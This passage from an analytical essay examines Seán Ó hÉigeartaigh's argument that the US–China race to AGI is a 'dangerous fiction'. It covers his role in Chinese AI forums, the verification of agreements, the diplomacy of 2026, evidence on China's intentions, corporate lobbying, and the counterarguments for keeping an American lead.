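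He said that he, like others, had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. He didn't want to spend the next summit, in India, trying to revive the Bletchley agenda. He thought that combining extreme risks with economic growth, diversity and present-day harms would produce a weak statement on all of them. He preferred a separate, narrower process for the security of the most advanced models, partly because the United States was more likely to accept it.

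He suggested that China and the United States could begin with dangers from criminals and other non-state groups. Both countries have far more computer systems to protect than any gang does, so both lose if hackers obtain a powerful model. They could share ways of securing models while still competing over everything else. Such an agreement would reduce one danger of a race but wouldn't slow it down, because Anthropic, OpenAI and their Chinese counterparts could all keep building towards AGI.

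### Hong Kong, Singapore and Shanghai

On 14 April 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke by video link to a workshop in Hong Kong, part of a regional summit of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation headquartered in Beijing. He co-leads the AI safety and governance programme of the organisation's specialist committee on AI. According to China Daily, a Chinese state outlet, he praised a report released at the summit and called for international cooperation, help for low- and middle-income countries so that they benefit from AI, and care in using AI, which he compared to a hammer that makes everything else a nail.

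In China Daily's account, he doesn't mention extinction, loss of control or an arms race. A podcast dated nine days later was almost entirely about those subjects. He may have chosen his subject to suit a workshop on sustainable development, or the reporter may have left out the gloomier parts. The hammer remark suggests that the reporter cut something, since people normally use that saying to mock anyone who uses the same tool for everything.

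Later that month he took part in the AI safety meeting in Singapore, according to SCAI's participant page. In the Paris commentary he had named Singapore as a country that might bring China and the West together, because it has good relations with both and had done something similar on cybersecurity. He warned that it might now be harder for Singapore to do this.

His most politically exposed role is as co-chair of the governance programme at the World AI Conference, held every year in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new international AI organisation at the conference in July 2025, and 29 countries founded it there a year later. The post places him near the centre of Chinese AI diplomacy, though it does not make him a party to that organisation.

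### Do the forums mainly serve China?

A critic could say that Beijing gets more from these events than Ó hÉigeartaigh does. According to China Daily, the founders of the World Internet Conference include two bodies that help run and protect China's internet, as well as Alibaba and Tencent. When a Cambridge academic praises the conference report, the event looks more international. He also has a professional stake in these contacts going well.

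The 2020 paper contains a partial reply. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that academics can work together even when they have strong criticisms of each other's governments, which is much harder for officials or company staff. They had also heard of Western workshops on Chinese AI that excluded Chinese participants, which can perpetuate misunderstandings. Anyone who wants to persuade Chinese researchers to take loss of control seriously will also have to talk to them, probably at an event the Chinese government approves of.

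This is a fair defence of attending the forums. But they aren't good evidence that the Chinese government doesn't intend to race to AGI, because a government that was secretly racing would also have good reason to host friendly conferences.

### Could anyone check an agreement?

Even sincere governments might not trust each other to keep a promise. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that inspectors can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) concludes that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military uses from civilian ones.

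Inspectors could start with the huge data centres that train the leading models, which are difficult to hide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this to work less well over time, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers advance without such large sites. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might itself help to monitor agreements. This help would come late for an agreement on how countries build AGI, and both sides would have to trust the AGI that did the monitoring.

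Imperfect checks can still be useful, though. In the invented example, if inspections reduce A's estimate that B will race from 50% to 25%, caution becomes the better choice, worth 7.5 against 7 for racing. This fails if A believes that the winner takes everything. Inspections could also backfire if they mostly reveal who is ahead, since that knowledge makes the danger worse in Armstrong's model. An inspection that showed how much safety work a rival was doing might be more useful than one that measured its best model.

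Ó hÉigeartaigh's proposal to start by cooperating against criminals and hackers avoids most of the problem, because each country would protect its own systems out of self-interest and neither would need to inspect the other much. The problem would return once they tried to agree on limits to AGI.

### What the diplomacy of 2026 has delivered

The World AI Cooperation Organization now has a founding treaty, 29 members and a headquarters in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China on 16 July, according to People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The other signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not the United States. The organization aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the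 Chinese state news agency Xinhua. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), however, described the organization as a push to shape the rules outside the UN system.

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with fourteen other AI bodies and agreements. Most of them work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but they gave the new organisation only one point out of five. Bodies earned a point each for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The treaty has since supplied a charter and a list of members, but Xinhua's report on it does not mention who will pay or how members will vote.

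They also found that the organisation would admit any state, whatever its political values, and would put development ahead of safety. This fits half of Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 ideal, the promise to share the benefits. President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. But the organisation can do little about an AGI race while one of the two supposed racers stays outside it. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, presented Xi's speech as a challenge to American dominance.

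In July, the United States and China were still preparing their first official AI talks under President Trump. Axios (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The channel is the closest anyone has come to what Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended after Paris, because two rivals can warn each other about a dangerous model without first agreeing to stop competing.

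Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Xi had used almost the same words in Shanghai in July, so this wasn't a new concession. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included that promise.

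## The argument that the US–China race to AGI is a dangerous fiction

On the London Futurists podcast in April 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the story of a US–China race to AGI had far more influence than the evidence justified. In the Metacast transcript, he says that it "strangles meaningful international governance at stillbirth" and creates the conditions for very reckless development. The paper he was writing at the time became "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in Rangeley and Fairfax's 2026 collection *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*. The collection also has chapters by the Chinese AI safety specialists Brian Tse and Yi Zeng.

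He then developed the argument with co-authors. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* for the magazine The Wire China. In April 2026 he completed "When the chips are down", a paper on technology companies' role in the race narrative, with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu, a journalist, based the article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* on the paper, and Transformer published it in May.

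"Dangerous fiction" combines four claims: that China's government is not now racing to AGI, that American companies and officials gain from saying it is, that this story weakens regulation and cooperation, and that repeating it could make it true. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a company can profit from a warning even if the warning is correct.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes at length from the chapter, where Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win." He accepts that an AGI race exists, but says it is mostly between American companies. He and Loke also accept that the US and China will compete over AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use GDP to explain how competition differs from a race. Countries compete to be richer, but none reaches a finishing line after which the others have lost.

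### What Beijing seems to want

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Liu's Transformer article. It resembles the 2015 Internet+ plan and aims to get AI into as many industries as possible, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That is cautious wording for a national priority, but it goes further than the AI+ Initiative.

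Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is close, and that it is unclear whether the leadership even wants it. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it may mean less than an English reader assumes. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

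Spending also suggests that China is not racing the US to AGI, although the comparisons are rough. Liu notes that Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese laboratories, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Amadori and colleagues cite a Chinese commitment of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, to AI and robotics. That money could pay for factory robots, as the AI+ plan would suggest, but it could also pay for AGI research.

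The gap in computing power is easier to see. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites doesn't give the national totals, but anyone trying to reach AGI by training ever larger models would want sites like Colossus 2, and China's are much smaller.

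### Is China unwilling or unable?

A sceptic would answer that the United States has spent years stopping China from buying the best chips, so China's shortage of them doesn't show what it wants. Liu's own sources partly support this. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told her that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer chips and less money, to bet everything on scale. If that is their reason, they might behave differently with more chips. Washington has already allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and in December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's newest chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models.

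The computing gap is therefore good evidence that China can't easily race in the American way, but only weak evidence that it doesn't want to. According to Liu, the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. That is a better sign that China doesn't want to race, because a state that was desperate for AGI but short of chips would have more reason to pool them than a state with plenty.

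Chinese company leaders are a harder problem for the argument. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI. They don't all mean the same thing by it, and some prominent Chinese scientists think true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. But their companies are clearly trying to build models as good as the American ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year of 2026 within a few percent of the leading American models of the time. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the AGI race as one between "predominantly" American companies, and he needs the qualifier because some Chinese companies are in it too. The Chinese government doesn't necessarily share their ambitions, though it could adopt them quickly.

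Published plans might also conceal a secret project. Rendall and colleagues reply that neither country shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies give away some of their best models with the government's support, which would be odd if the government thought those models would soon determine who ruled the world. But China may have taken at least a small step towards secrecy. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that the authorities told Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal confidential information or be detained.

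Outsiders can check some of this without relying on anyone's stated plans. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests monitoring how much electricity Chinese data centres draw from the grid, tracking smuggled chips and keeping lists of the most important researchers. A sudden concentration of chips and people at one site would be strong evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's first claim. Until such evidence appears, the claim holds, but only for the Chinese government and only for now, as he and Loke were careful to write that China is "not presently racing".

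### Who gains from the story

Liu traces the American version to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. That year, according to a New Yorker report she cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

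Others used the idea of a race with China for different purposes. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sold AI services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

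The story of a US–China race came to focus on AGI under President Biden. A commission chaired by Eric Schmidt had called in 2021 for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the administration imposed sweeping restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. After the release of ChatGPT, some officials came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Several officials in the Trump administration doubt this but still call it a race, and they define winning as getting the world to use American chips and software.

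By then companies could use the story of a race with China to justify almost any request. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than thirty times, in support of proposals ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules on training data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 on the need to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Liu reports that the fund now manages over $1.5 billion.

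This is the best documented of the four claims, but it doesn't show that the people involved were lying, and Liu says some of them are probably sincere. Their interests also conflict. Anthropic has called for tighter chip controls to stay ahead of China, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling chips more widely. Because the race story supports both policies, it can't be the basis for choosing between them.

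Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, describing the narrative as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The lobbying record is better evidence that these actors promoted the narrative than that they constructed it. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of earlier academic and policy writing, found critics who made a similar point about commercial interests. But it traced the framing largely to governments and policy experts who worried about military uses of AI, a concern they could have had without Silicon Valley's influence.

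### Regulation and cooperation

California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website urging Californians to oppose it because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly on the ground that it regulated models by their size, regardless of their use. The campaign shows that opponents of regulation thought the China argument was worth paying for, but not that the argument led to the veto.

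Statements from people in office are stronger evidence. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the military to adopt AI in many of its systems and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth was openly making the trade Ó hÉigeartaigh warns about. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with rules.

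American race rhetoric may also affect people abroad who would otherwise be allies. When Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025, the Trump administration had just published its AI plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes how such rhetoric could weaken safety policy in Beijing.

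Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think China is keen to cooperate on AI risks. They point to a national AI law in preparation since 2023, the Communist Party's 2024 call for a system of AI security oversight, and an association set up in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. They blame some of the lack of progress on American decisions, such as leaving Chinese institutions out of the international network of those institutes. These points are reasonable, but most of their evidence that China is keen to cooperate is official Chinese statements. They are much more suspicious of American companies' statements, although China also has interests to serve and can gain a reputation for caring about safety with little effort.

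Another problem the chapter raises is that some officials expect superintelligence within years, while others see AI as an important but ordinary technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if the decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of what a nuclear weapon could do. Two governments would struggle to agree on limits to something that one of them considered a fantasy, even if they trusted each other completely.

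The story of a race has made it easier to argue against rules and harder to argue for talks, but "strangles" is now too strong. In September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China while Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The talks have produced little so far, but the two governments started them without giving up the story.

### Could the fiction come true?

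Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could help to start one. The invented example of two developers shows how a change in beliefs alone might start a race. Rendall and colleagues apply this idea to China, which may feel forced to race if it thinks the United States is already racing. Verity Harding, who was DeepMind's first global head of policy, also calls the arms race framing a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

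The mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that it is operating. The closest evidence is the effect of the chip controls. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the chance that they encouraged innovation in China is no smaller than the chance that they held it back. If they did encourage it, a policy meant to win the race has given China a reason to build the chip industry it would need to race. But many countries would like their own chip industry, and wanting one is very different from wanting to reach AGI first.

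The question would also be hard to settle afterwards. If Beijing announced a crash programme next year, American hawks would say they had been right about China all along, and Ó hÉigeartaigh could say they had provoked it. Chinese documents showing whether officials had decided to race because of American policy would help settle the question, but they might not become public for decades.

A government that wrongly believes it is in a race can do damage even if its rival never joins in. Many scientists worked on the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany was nowhere near building one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that the leaders of a government AGI project could take catastrophic risks if they believed in a race that wasn't happening, and notes that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress before.

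Companies may race whatever the two governments do. This is part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's own argument, but it limits what he could achieve by winning it. If everybody in Washington stopped believing in a race with China, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be trying to beat each other. They would have lost their best excuse for avoiding regulation, but somebody would still have to write the regulations and get them passed.

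### The case for keeping a lead

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for racing depends on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who owns it, and somebody else is racing or is likely to start. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about China's plans bears only on whether somebody else is already racing. A supporter of racing could accept everything he says about China's current plans and still want to be well ahead in case those plans change.

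Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a case of this kind in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". In his "entente" strategy, which he credited to a draft from the RAND think tank, a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. States that refused would face a much stronger, AI-equipped military. Amodei feared that China could otherwise overtake the democracies economically and militarily.

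Aschenbrenner also argued that a healthy lead would help with safety, because the leading country could "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to do more work on alignment. A country with a rival just behind it couldn't risk slowing down. Supporters of racing also argue that researchers need powerful models to learn how to align them, so slowing AI down would slow alignment research too.

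These are serious arguments, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's published work answers them less fully than his allies' work does. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China accepting that it will fall permanently behind, when it might attack first. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home, and that a lead would improve safety only if Washington used it for that purpose, which they see little sign of under Trump. Companies also don't always give alignment research the resources they promise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI disbanded its superintelligence alignment team in 2024, after reportedly breaking a commitment to give it 20% of the company's computing power.

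The American lead may also be small. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) put it at a couple of years at most and perhaps only months. It also called the race a "convenient fiction", though for a different reason from Ó hÉigeartaigh's. It argued that new techniques spread too quickly for the winner to matter, whereas he thinks the first AGI could matter enormously.

Competition between American companies makes the problem worse. If the United States were a year ahead of China but OpenAI were only a month ahead of Anthropic, OpenAI couldn't use the year to work on safety, because Anthropic would pass it in the second month. Only a rule that bound all the American companies would let them use the year this way, and they have often used the idea of a race with China to argue against such rules. Amodei now seems to accept part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he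 proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he still opposes a general pause.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends acceleration on other grounds in "Racing toward clarity", an essay in a 2025 RAND collection on AI and international security. She argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her for the idea that AGI might be less prone than people to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort decisions, so fewer wars would start by mistake. If uncertainty is what makes the present dangerous, there is also a case for getting through it quickly.

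But a race would probably create new uncertainty faster than it removed existing uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to disagree about whose AI is stronger, because nobody can measure it well, and two countries that each think they are ahead may both be willing to fight. AI that falls short of superintelligence might also miss things that people grasp intuitively. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that a machine built to assume that its opponents are rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Kreps's argument works best once very capable and reliable AGI exists, and is much less reassuring about the years before that, when the race would take place.

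Rendall and colleagues also propose that governments share solutions to the alignment problem, an idea that supporters of a lead could accept. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It was competing hard with the Soviets but did not want them to lose control of a warhead. The same reasoning would apply to alignment, whether or not governments first agreed that they were in a race.
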